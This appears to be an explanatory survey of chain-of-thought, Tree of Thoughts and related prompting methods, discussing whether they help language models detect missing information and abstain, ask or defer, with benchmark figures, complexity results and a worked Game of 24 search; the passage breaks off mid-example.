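# Chain-of-Thought, Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts: what they add to reasoning, and why they do not tell a model when to defer

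## Reasoning prompts and missing information: the basic ideas

Chain-of-thought prompting, Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts are methods for getting a large language model to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers introduced them in 2022 and 2023 to help models with problems that take several steps, such as school arithmetic, number puzzles, planning and sorting. These problems include all the information needed to solve them, but questions from real users often leave out a fact that the answer depends on. A good response is then to say so, to ask for the fact, or to pass the decision to someone who has it. Whether step-by-step reasoning helps a model do any of this is disputed.

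### Prompts, sampling and thoughts

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". In their toy vocabulary of four words, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program samples a word, meaning that it draws one at random according to these probabilities, then adds it to the end and computes new probabilities for the next word.

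Because the model samples its words, the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. In the same toy example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95, so nearly every run continues the same way. A temperature of 100 makes the four words equally likely. Some reasoning methods depend on this variation because they draw many answers to one question and compare them.

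A prompt is the text that a user supplies, and the model continues it. If a prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", the model should assign the highest probability to "Charles" as the next word, and then to "Darwin". Answering a question and declining to answer it are both ways of continuing the text. A model writes "I don't know" only when those words are probable enough, and the procedure does not stop automatically when a fact is missing.

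Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) defined two common kinds of prompt in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction or question and no examples. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the question, typically 10 to 100 in their tests. Neither kind of prompt changes the parameters, and the examples affect the output only as part of the text that the model continues. Jurafsky and Martin add that examples seem to work mostly by showing the task and the output format, since even examples with wrong answers can improve results.

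A "thought", in this literature, is one intermediate piece of text that a model writes on the way to an answer. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, used the word for anything from a line of arithmetic to a paragraph-long writing plan, and Besta, Memedi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts*, define it more generally as a step in solving the task. The three methods arrange thoughts in different shapes:

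- In a chain, the model writes one thought after another and then the answer.
- In a tree, the model writes several alternatives for the next thought, and an evaluator (a prompt or program that scores thoughts) settles which of them to pursue.
- In a graph, a thought can also build on several earlier ones at once, as when the model merges two sorted sublists into one sorted list.

### Three reasons for a wrong answer

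A model may fail because the computation is hard. In the Game of 24, the player must use each of four numbers once, with basic arithmetic, to reach 24. If the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). The prompt contains everything needed, but a solution can be hard to find. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 of the harder games, and it solved 4% of them with a chain-of-thought prompt.

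A model may instead have a knowledge gap, meaning it lacks a piece of general knowledge. If it never learned who wrote *The Origin of Species*, or cannot recall the name, arithmetic and planning will not produce it, but anyone could look it up in a library.

The remaining case is an information gap, where the prompt omits a fact about the user's situation. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models decline questions that they should decline, gives the example of an owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who wants to know how much to give her. The calculation is a single multiplication, but it requires the dog's weight. No reference book contains that number and no larger model would have learned it, but the owner can supply it in a few seconds.

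A question with missing information also differs from one that nobody has the answer to. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish the two by whether further details would help. Knowing the dog's weight settles the dose, but more context does not help with a question that has no agreed answer. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) likewise separates defects in the query from limits of the model's knowledge. It puts refusals on grounds of safety or values, which are a different subject, in a separate category.

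Some experimental evidence supports the distinction between hard computation and missing information. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models reasoning problems that each lacked one fact and asked them to choose the question that would supply it from a list. The models of the time scored over 80% on school mathematics but under 50% on logic and planning, and they struggled to choose the right question even when they could solve the complete problem. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to problems that lack several facts. Its models solved the logic problems once the experimenters supplied the missing values, so they had failed the incomplete versions because they didn't get the information, not because they couldn't reason with it.

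### When a question has an answer

Most of what follows needs only a small example from *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025). John bought some apples and gave 3 to Mary. The question is, "How many apples did he originally have?"

In the complete version, the second sentence goes on "and now has 5 left". If x is the original number and r is the number left, then x − 3 = r. Since r is 5, the answer is x = 8. Without a value for r, the equation has two unknowns, and x could be any whole number from 3 up.

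Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, turn this into a definition. Let c be the context, q the question, and F(c, q) the set of answers that the context supports. The question is answerable if the set has exactly one member:

|F(c, q)| = 1

Otherwise it is underspecified. For the complete apples problem, F is {8}. For the shortened one, it is the infinite set {3, 4, 5, …}. The definition also covers cases where F is empty. For example, if John started with 10 apples, gave away 3 and had 5 left, with no other apples changing hands, no number would fit. "Underspecified" is a slightly odd name for this case, because the facts conflict.

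Whether a question is answerable depends on the question, not on what the model writes. A model that replies "8" to the shortened problem may be right about John, but nothing in the problem supports that answer. Huang and colleagues point to MediQ, a medical benchmark that begins each case with incomplete information, on which a model with 30 billion parameters got roughly 60–70% of cases right before it had obtained any more. Testing accuracy in this way can't show whether a model noticed that information was missing. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes the error another way, as answering a different question from the one the user asked. The reply "8" is a correct answer to the longer apples problem, which includes the 5 that the model supplied itself.

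The definition also relies on an ordinary reading of the text. Even the complete problem does not state that John ate none of the apples, or that he had none before he went shopping. Readers assume both, and if such facts had to be stated, hardly any word problem would be answerable. Models can also make the mistake of requiring them. Liu and colleagues report that their method for finding gaps sometimes flagged a fact as missing when the problem implied it.

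Ambiguity is a related but separate defect. Suppose John has 8 apples and gives 3 to Mary and Ann. He has 5 left if the women share 3 apples and 2 left if each gets 3. Both readings lead to an answer, but it is unclear which one the writer meant. Li and colleagues use "underspecified" only for a problem that has a clear reading but can't be solved without another fact. Gu's definition, which counts only supported answers, would cover both kinds of problem.

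### Detecting, abstaining, asking and deferring

Faced with the shortened apples problem, a model might do four different things that writers on the subject often run together.

Detection means recognising, in the reasoning or the answer, that the number of apples left is missing. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, for instance by replying that there is not enough information. Asking means putting a clarifying question to the user, such as how many apples John has now. Deferral means handing the decision to a person or another system better placed to make it. That would be John in the apple example, and it might be the vet in the dog example, since the vet has the dog's weight on file and can also judge whether the dose is sensible.

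Published abstention figures usually cover more than abstention in this narrow sense. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that refrains from a direct answer, including one that expresses uncertainty or asks for clarification. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word to cover hedging, admitting ignorance and asking. This broad definition is reasonable for testing whether a model avoids unsupported answers, but it hides differences between these responses that matter here.

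A model may recognise that information is missing and still answer. Gu and colleagues examined reasoning models, which developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, and had another model read that reasoning for signs that the first had recognised a gap. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recognised missing information in 45.3% of the underspecified questions but abstained on only 18.6%. On more than a quarter of the questions, it wrote that something was missing and answered anyway. The abstention rate alone would not distinguish those cases from the ones where it missed the gap.

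Asking requires more than abstaining, because the model has to work out which fact would help. Telling the dog's owner "I need more information" would be true but not very useful. Deferring also requires judging who else is in a better position to answer, and the tests described so far do not measure this judgement.

Stating an assumption and then answering fits none of the four responses neatly. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out research for a user, sorts their behaviour on incomplete requests into asking a question, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of having recognised a problem. "If John has 5 left, he had 8" states an assumption and proceeds. It involves detection, and it commits the model to nothing false. Wen and colleagues would probably class it as partial abstention, their term for a response that both answers and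 holds back. For the dog, a conditional answer ("5 mg for each kilogram she weighs") may well be the most useful reply.

### Abstention recall and over-abstention

The usual measure of success is abstention recall, the share of cases in which the model abstains when it should. The over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. The invented counts below are for a test of 100 questions, 60 answerable and 40 underspecified.

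| | Model A | Model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct answer | 51 | 0 |
| Answerable, wrong answer | 6 | 0 |
| Answerable, abstains | 3 | 60 |
| Underspecified, answers anyway | 24 | 0 |
| Underspecified, abstains | 16 | 40 |
| **Abstention recall** | 16/40 = 40% | 40/40 = 100% |
| **Over-abstention rate** | 3/60 = 5% | 60/60 = 100% |

Recall is calculated only from the 40 questions where abstaining is right, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every prompt would score perfectly and still be useless. Its over-abstention rate would reveal the problem, because it would also abstain on every question it should answer.

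Kirichenko and colleagues use precision, the share of abstentions that were correct, to guard against constant abstention. Model A has a precision of 16/19, or 84%, and the model that always abstains has 40%. But precision depends on the mix of questions. In a test with 90 underspecified questions out of 100, a model that always abstains would reach 90%. They found that precision was generally high among the models they tested, so they concentrated on recall.

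Figures from different papers are not always comparable. Wen and colleagues' formula for recall also includes wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator, in effect counting them as cases where the model should have abstained. By that formula, Model A scores 16/46, about 35%. The counts are also somewhat imprecise, because a second language model usually decides whether a response is an abstention. The one used in *AbstentionBench* agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so a gap of a few points between two models deserves little weight.

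Tsvilodub and colleagues want models to abstain only in critical cases, because ordinary requests are often vague and a model that declined to answer all of them would be useless. Perfect recall is therefore not always the aim. A wrong guess about the dog's weight could harm her, while one about John's apples is harmless.

The dispute is over whether reasoning in a chain, tree or graph also makes a model more likely to notice that information is missing and then abstain, ask or defer. One view is that these methods work forward from the given facts as if those facts were complete, as Liu and colleagues argue of chains and trees. The other is that a model that writes out its steps will eventually reach the one that needs the missing information, and can stop there.

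## Chain-of-thought prompting: what written steps add

Chain-of-thought prompting started as a small change to the few-shot prompt, which includes solved examples. These examples usually give only a question and its answer. If the user also writes out the steps in between, the model tends to write steps for the new question too. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and tested it on arithmetic, commonsense questions and symbol puzzles.

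### Worked examples with steps

Their opening illustration puts one solved problem before a new one. Shortened a little, the two versions look like this:

| | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? | The same |
| Example answer | 11 | He started with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. |
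| New question | A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6. How many are there? | The same |
| Model's output | 27 | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. |

The prompts differ only in the answer to the example. For the arithmetic tests, Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight on nearly every benchmark. The hardest was GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that take several steps. The models solved these percentages of it:

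| Model (parameters) | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM (8 billion) | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM (62 billion) | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3 (6.7 billion) | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 6.5 | 14.3 |

Writing out steps made the smaller models slightly worse. They wrote fluent chains that did not make sense, and sometimes never reached an answer. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a gain at around 100 billion parameters, although their own results show that PaLM's score tripled with steps at 62 billion. One example suggests how the extra size helped. When asked how many 6-inch pieces Tracy could cut from 4 feet of wire, the 62-billion-parameter model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest model first converted the 4 feet to 48 inches and answered 8.

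The gain also depended on how many steps a problem needed. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the largest PaLM model's score from 42.2% to 94.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. On problems with a single operation, the model scored 94.1% with or without written steps.

The wording of the examples had a fairly small effect on GSM8K. LaMDA solved between 14% and 18% of the problems with examples by three different people, and 11% with a deliberately terse set. The effect was larger on a puzzle about tracking coin flips, where the same model's score ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the examples.

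Wei and colleagues also read 100 of the chains LaMDA wrote for GSM8K problems. Of the 50 that led to a correct answer, all but one or two were sound. Of the 50 that led to a wrong answer, 46% were nearly right, with an arithmetic slip or one missing step, and the other 54% misread the problem or were incoherent. A model can therefore misread a problem and still write a complete, confident chain.

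Chain-of-thought prompting no longer depends much on model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the minimum size at which chains of thought work has been shrinking, partly because developers fine-tune models to write them.

### One sentence in place of the examples

Writing examples for every new kind of task is tedious. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" could give much of the benefit of examples. Their method calls the model twice. The first prompt contains the question and that sentence, and the model continues with a chain of thought. The second contains the first prompt, the chain of thought and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes.

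With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy on MultiArith was 17.7% without the sentence and 78.7% with it. On GSM8K, the sentence raised it from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%, but someone had to write them.

Written steps did not help with commonsense questions. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but this comparison mostly measured whether the model replied in the expected form. When Kojima and colleagues changed the phrase that asks for the final answer to a plain "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them.

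If the model's chain for the shortened apples problem concluded that the number left was missing, the second call would still ask for a numeral, and the scoring program would keep the first number it found. From an output of "probably 375 and 376", for example, it kept 375. This procedure suits tests in which every problem has an answer, but it discards any remark in the chain that something is missing.

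### Taking a vote among chains

Both procedures take the most probable word at each point, so they produce one chain, and an early slip can spoil the rest of it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many chains instead and took a vote. If the i-th of m chains ends in the answer aᵢ, the method returns

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

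where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if the chain ended in a, and 0 otherwise. In other words, it throws away the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. If 24 of 40 chains for the cafeteria problem ended in 9, ten in 27 and the rest in assorted numbers, the vote would return 9. (These counts are invented.)

The method relies on correct chains agreeing more often than faulty ones. A problem may have several correct solutions that all lead to the same number, while mistakes tend to lead to different numbers. The vote doesn't help when a mistake is common. If most chains overlooked the 6 apples that the cafeteria bought, the majority answer would be 3.

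Voting over 40 chains per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, from 60.1% to 78.0%. UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, gained only about three points. Gains on commonsense tests were smaller than on GSM8K, with PaLM rising from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA. Voting also works without worked examples. Kojima and colleagues report that it raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.0% to 70.1% with the step-by-step sentence alone.

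Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the chain, adjusted for its length. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% when every vote counted equally. The model gave all its chains nearly the same probability, and Wang and colleagues concluded that it could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones very well.

Counting votes requires answers that a program can match, so the method is limited to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. The size of the majority might also indicate uncertainty, but this use is separate from raising accuracy.

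### Why writing the steps down helps

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel, using the output of the previous layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it produces the next token, however long the question is.

Written steps get around this limit. Each new token is added to the text, and the model runs all its layers again with that token as part of its input. If the token records an intermediate result, the next run can build on that result.

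Suppose a prompt lists 30 shuffles of five cups and asks for their final order. To answer immediately, the model must combine all 30 shuffles in one pass through its layers. If it writes down the order after each shuffle, each pass only has to apply one shuffle to the last order it wrote. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the number of layers limits how many serial operations a model can perform without a chain, and writing T steps raises that number to T.

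To make the claim exact, they compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. They assume a fixed number of layers and numbers stored with a fixed number of bits, and prove two results:

- Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates.
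- With T steps, and internal vectors whose length grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can solve.

Roughly, each written token can record the output of one circuit gate. A very short chain adds little, because a transformer is still limited to AC⁰ if its number of steps grows only logarithmically with input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, allow the precision to grow slowly with the length of the text and ask how the number of steps matters. Let n be the length of the input and CoT(t(n)) the set of problems that some transformer can decide after writing t(n) intermediate tokens. They prove that

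TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

So t(n) written tokens are enough to imitate t(n) steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In the other direction, a machine whose memory is of the order of t(n) + log n can do anything that the transformer can. A second upper bound says that a machine can also imitate the transformer in time of about t(n)² + n², ignoring logarithmic factors. For particular lengths of chain, these bounds give the following:

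| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None (an earlier result) | Only problems in TC⁰, which is AC⁰ with an added gate that takes a majority vote of its inputs |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L, solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, and nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

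A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check in one pass. The cups fall into this class because five cups have only 120 possible orders, so a linear number of steps is enough however long the list of shuffles. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete reasoning problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer with no limit on the length of its chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. The proofs use the written tokens to keep track of the machine's state and tape contents.

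The results about what a chain makes possible assume an idealised form of attention (the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens) and small changes to the standard design. The claim that a linear chain adds power over no chain also depends on an unproved but widely believed conjecture, which *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives as TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. This means that constant-depth circuits can't solve every problem in NC¹, a class that contains all regular languages, including the cups problem.

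Small experiments fit the theory. Li and colleagues trained transformers on four artificial tasks, with and without intermediate steps. One task was adding numbers modulo a fixed number, which a network can do in parallel. A single layer was enough for the simplest version, deciding whether a count is odd or even. The other three, which included combining shuffles of five objects, appear to need serial work. On those tasks, a few layers were enough with steps, but without steps the networks needed a great many layers or failed.

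Wei and colleagues had already tested some rival explanations by altering the prompt. Extra tokens without intermediate results did not help. When LaMDA wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it would have needed, it scored 6.4% on GSM8K, almost the same as the 6.5% it got with no steps. Reasoning written after the answer, too late to affect it, did not help either, and the score was 6.1%. With the full chain of thought, LaMDA scored 14.3%.

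A more recent example shows what can happen when a model gives its answer before writing out its reasoning. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, gave two models a problem about mixing fruit drinks. Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics, calculated 6 litres of water from one drink and 9 from the other, and answered 15. Llama 3.1 began with "16 liters", calculated the correct 15 a few sentences later, and then gave further steps that led back to 16.

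A model can still do a good deal in a single pass through its layers. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of task at which frontier models reach that success rate has roughly doubled every year since 2019.

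The theorems concern what a network could compute with some setting of its parameters. They do not show that training finds that setting, or that a particular chain is correct. They also take the input as given. A model has only the prompt and its parameters to work from, however long the chain, so it cannot calculate the dog's weight in the prednisone example. But one can work out from the prompt whether the stated facts fix a single answer, and longer serial computation could in principle help with that.

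### Which tasks benefit

If steps help mainly by allowing longer calculations, the gains should be largest on tasks that involve calculation. Sprague, Yin and colleagues checked this in two ways in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024). First, they went through 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, in 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path in a graph, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

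"To CoT or not to CoT?" also reports its own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. The largest gains from written steps were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. On commonsense, reading comprehension and language understanding, they made little or no difference. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

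They call a problem symbolic if it translates naturally into an agreed formal system, as 12 × 4 does. A question about where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day has no such translation. The pattern had a few exceptions, including one that matters for abstention. In an earlier paper they reviewed, writing out steps had helped when models were asked to state how confident they were.

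Sprague and colleagues also separated planning, in which a model turns a problem into equations or a formal plan, from execution, in which it works through them. Chain of thought helped mostly with execution. A model that wrote the plan and passed it to a symbolic solver, which carries out such plans exactly, did better than one that used chain of thought for both stages.

This division matters when information is missing. In the shortened apples problem, the equation x − r = 3 has two unknowns, so the gap is visible at the planning stage, before anyone tries to solve it. If written steps mostly improve the solving, they help least at the planning stage, where the gap first appears.

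Older results complicate this a little. When Wei and colleagues had LaMDA write only an equation before its answer, it scored 5.4% on GSM8K, lower than with no steps. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. The model's equation took 25% of the 20 minutes instead of the 4 points, and the model also got the arithmetic wrong. When it wrote its steps in sentences, it got 5 points for the second period and 9 in total. So for that model at least, writing in ordinary language also helped it understand the question.

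Written steps can also hurt performance. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning at several levels of difficulty. A reasoning prompt raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 12 to 18 points on the easier levels but lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B by 15.6 points on a middle level. The hardest level required output in a strict data format, and much of the loss there came from formatting errors. Mistral-7B produced valid output 70.4% of the time without the reasoning prompt and 7.3% of the time with it.

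### From a prompt to a trained habit

By 2024 many models were writing steps without a special prompt. Developers had included many step-by-step solutions in the training data, and Sprague and colleagues observed that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out steps by default on reasoning problems.

Reasoning models take this further because they are trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) traces the development from chain-of-thought prompts to OpenAI's o1 (2024) and then to DeepSeek-R1, which brought the approach to models whose parameters anyone can download. Some later models, such as Qwen3, let the user switch reasoning on or off.

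In outline, developers train the model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or coding tasks with tests. The model samples several chains for each problem. With the complete apples problem, some might end in 8 and others in 2 or 5. A program rewards the chains that end in 8, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the text of those chains more probable and that of the others less probable. The procedure repeats this over many problems.

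This training doesn't require anyone to write or grade the steps. If chains that check an intermediate result, or go back and try another method, reach the right answer more often, training makes these behaviours more common and the chains longer. Salah and Muneer (2026) note in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* that DeepSeek-R1 developed self-checking, reflection and long chains in this way. The reward requires a correct answer to compare with, so a developer who also wants the model to abstain on unanswerable questions has to decide separately what to reward on those questions.

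This training makes the old prompt largely redundant. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI told o1 users to avoid chain-of-thought prompts because the model already reasons internally. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later advised leaving out the phrase "think step by step" when prompting models in the series. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the desired outcome and avoiding step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters.

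Independent tests have mostly produced similar results. A 2025 Wharton report by Meincke and colleagues on the decreasing value of chain-of-thought prompts found that they had minimal benefit for reasoning models. Salah and Muneer summarise the result by saying that these models produce their chains whatever the prompt.

Salah and Muneer tested Grok-4.1, an xAI model whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off. They used 39 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, four temperatures, and prompts with and without the line "Solve this step by step". With reasoning on, adding the line made no difference to the number of problems solved at one temperature, lowered it at two and raised it at the fourth. They read this as an interaction between prompt and temperature, but each difference was only two or three problems, and the model attempted each problem once per setting.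 Across the four temperatures, it succeeded in 87 of 156 attempts without the line and 85 with it. By contrast, switching on the reasoning mode raised accuracy at temperature 0 from 9.0% to 53.8%.

Explicitly asking a model for steps may even make it worse at programming. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) found that GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini did consistently worse on coding tasks with a chain-of-thought prompt. The paper suggests, as a plausible explanation, that the prompt duplicates planning the models already do.

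More reasoning does not always help much either. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on multiple-choice questions with reasoning on and off, and found that the gain from turning it on was six times as large in one model as in the other. With reasoning on, raising the token limit from 1,024 to 8,192 added between 0.5 and 2.1 points in the four models compared. The models rarely used the extra tokens, averaging at most a fifth of the larger limit.

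The same test shows that it has become hard to observe a model without a chain of thought. An August 2025 version of GPT-5 still wrote hidden reasoning on 18.2% of questions when set to produce none, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no setting to turn it off. So leaving "think step by step" out of a prompt no longer gives a comparison without reasoning.

For models without this heavy training, the sentence still has some value. Pushkin and colleagues measured its effect on GSM8K in August 2026, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all released in 2024. The last column gives the best score that each model reached with worked examples by people, across several numbers of examples and ways of reading off the answer:

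| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The sentence added 14 points for Llama, the least specialised of the three, and a little over two for the others. Worked examples, the original form of the method, helped only Llama and lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that having to copy the examples' style and format distracts a model that already has its own way of setting out a solution. Examples that the models had written themselves did much less harm, and Qwen and Llama scored higher with them than with the problem alone, which supports this explanation.

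The result affects how to judge newer methods, because researchers often compare them with a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt. If that prompt lowers the model's performance, part of the apparent improvement comes from the weak baseline. Chain length also matters. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses problems about whether two points in a graph are connected to argue that a single long chain can be worth exponentially many short ones. On such problems, taking a vote among more short chains is a poor substitute for extending one chain.

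## Tree of Thoughts: what search over partial solutions adds

A single chain of thought rarely recovers from a bad start. Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-4's chains in the Game of 24 had already failed after the first equation. For example, given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a chain that opens with 4 + 9 = 13 has 10, 13 and 13 left, and no combination of those makes 24. Voting did not help much, as the most common answer among 100 chains was correct for only 9% of the puzzles.

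Tree of Thoughts instead compares several candidates for each step and pursues the best. In the 1950s, Newell, Shaw and Simon introduced the idea of problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. Such a search needs a heuristic, a rough estimate of how promising each partial solution is. Engineers programmed the heuristic for the chess computer Deep Blue, while AlphaGo learned its heuristic for Go. Tree of Thoughts gets its estimates by prompting the language model.

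### Four choices and a loop

Each node of the tree is a state containing the problem x and the thoughts written so far, s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ]. Anyone applying the method to a new task has to decide what counts as a thought, how to generate candidates, how to score them and how to search the tree.

A thought should be small enough for the model to write varied, sensible candidates, and big enough for it to judge whether they help. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too big to write coherently. Yao and colleagues used one equation for the Game of 24, one word for crosswords and a short plan for a writing task. (A node could also hold a question to a user, but that is a different design.)

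Tree of Thoughts generates candidate thoughts in two ways. The model can sample several independently from the same prompt, which works well for paragraphs because the samples tend to differ. Independent samples of short thoughts, such as equations, would often repeat each other, so the model instead lists different candidates in response to a single prompt.

The evaluator also comes in two forms. With a value prompt, the model rates one state at a time, using a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "likely" or "impossible". To do this, it looks a step or two ahead (5, 5 and 14 add up to 24) and uses common sense (1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24). With a vote prompt, the model compares several states and picks the most promising. This suits tasks such as writing, where comparing two drafts is easier than scoring one. Yao and colleagues expected the scores to be only "approximately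 helpful".

The search itself can be breadth-first or depth-first. A depth-first search follows the most promising candidate as far as it will go. If the score of a state is at or below a set threshold, the search prunes that state, meaning that it abandons it and everything that would have followed, and backtracks to the previous state to try the next candidate. A breadth-first search moves all its surviving states forward together:

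1. Start with a set that contains only the problem, S₀ = {x}.
2. For each state in the current set, have the model write up to k candidate thoughts. Each candidate, added to its state, makes a new state.
3. Have the evaluator score all the new states.
4. Keep the b states with the highest scores and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the tree is T levels deep.
6. Take the highest-scoring state at the last level and have the model write an answer from it.

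An ordinary program runs this loop and calls the model only to write candidates, score them and give the final answer. If the program generates one candidate per step and keeps one state, the procedure reduces to a chain of thought.

In the same month, Long (2023) independently published a version in *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought*. Its checker was a program that tested each partial solution against the puzzle's rules. The system stored earlier positions, and a controller returned it to the previous one if the checker found an error or more than five continuations had failed. With GPT-3.5, it solved all ten 3×3 sudoku-like grids, nine of ten 4×4 grids and eight of ten 5×5 grids. Prompts with worked examples solved about half of the grids in the two larger sizes.

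### One puzzle through two levels

In the Game of 24, the numbers left after each equation are all that matters for the next one. Suppose the model proposes four first equations for 4, 9, 10 and 13, and the search keeps the best three. The labels here are illustrative:

| First equation | Numbers left | Label | Evaluator's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure | (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 |
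| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | likely | The numbers are a suitable size |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | likely | 23 is close to 24 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible | Quick trials give 16, 36 and 39 |

The search discards the last of these. The third label is a mistake, because 4, 9 and 23 cannot make 24, but a few quick trials would not reveal that. At the next level the model extends the three survivors:

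| Numbers before | Second equation | Numbers left | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | sure |
| 4, 4, 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | impossible |
| 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | sure |
| 4, 9, 23 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 23 | impossible |

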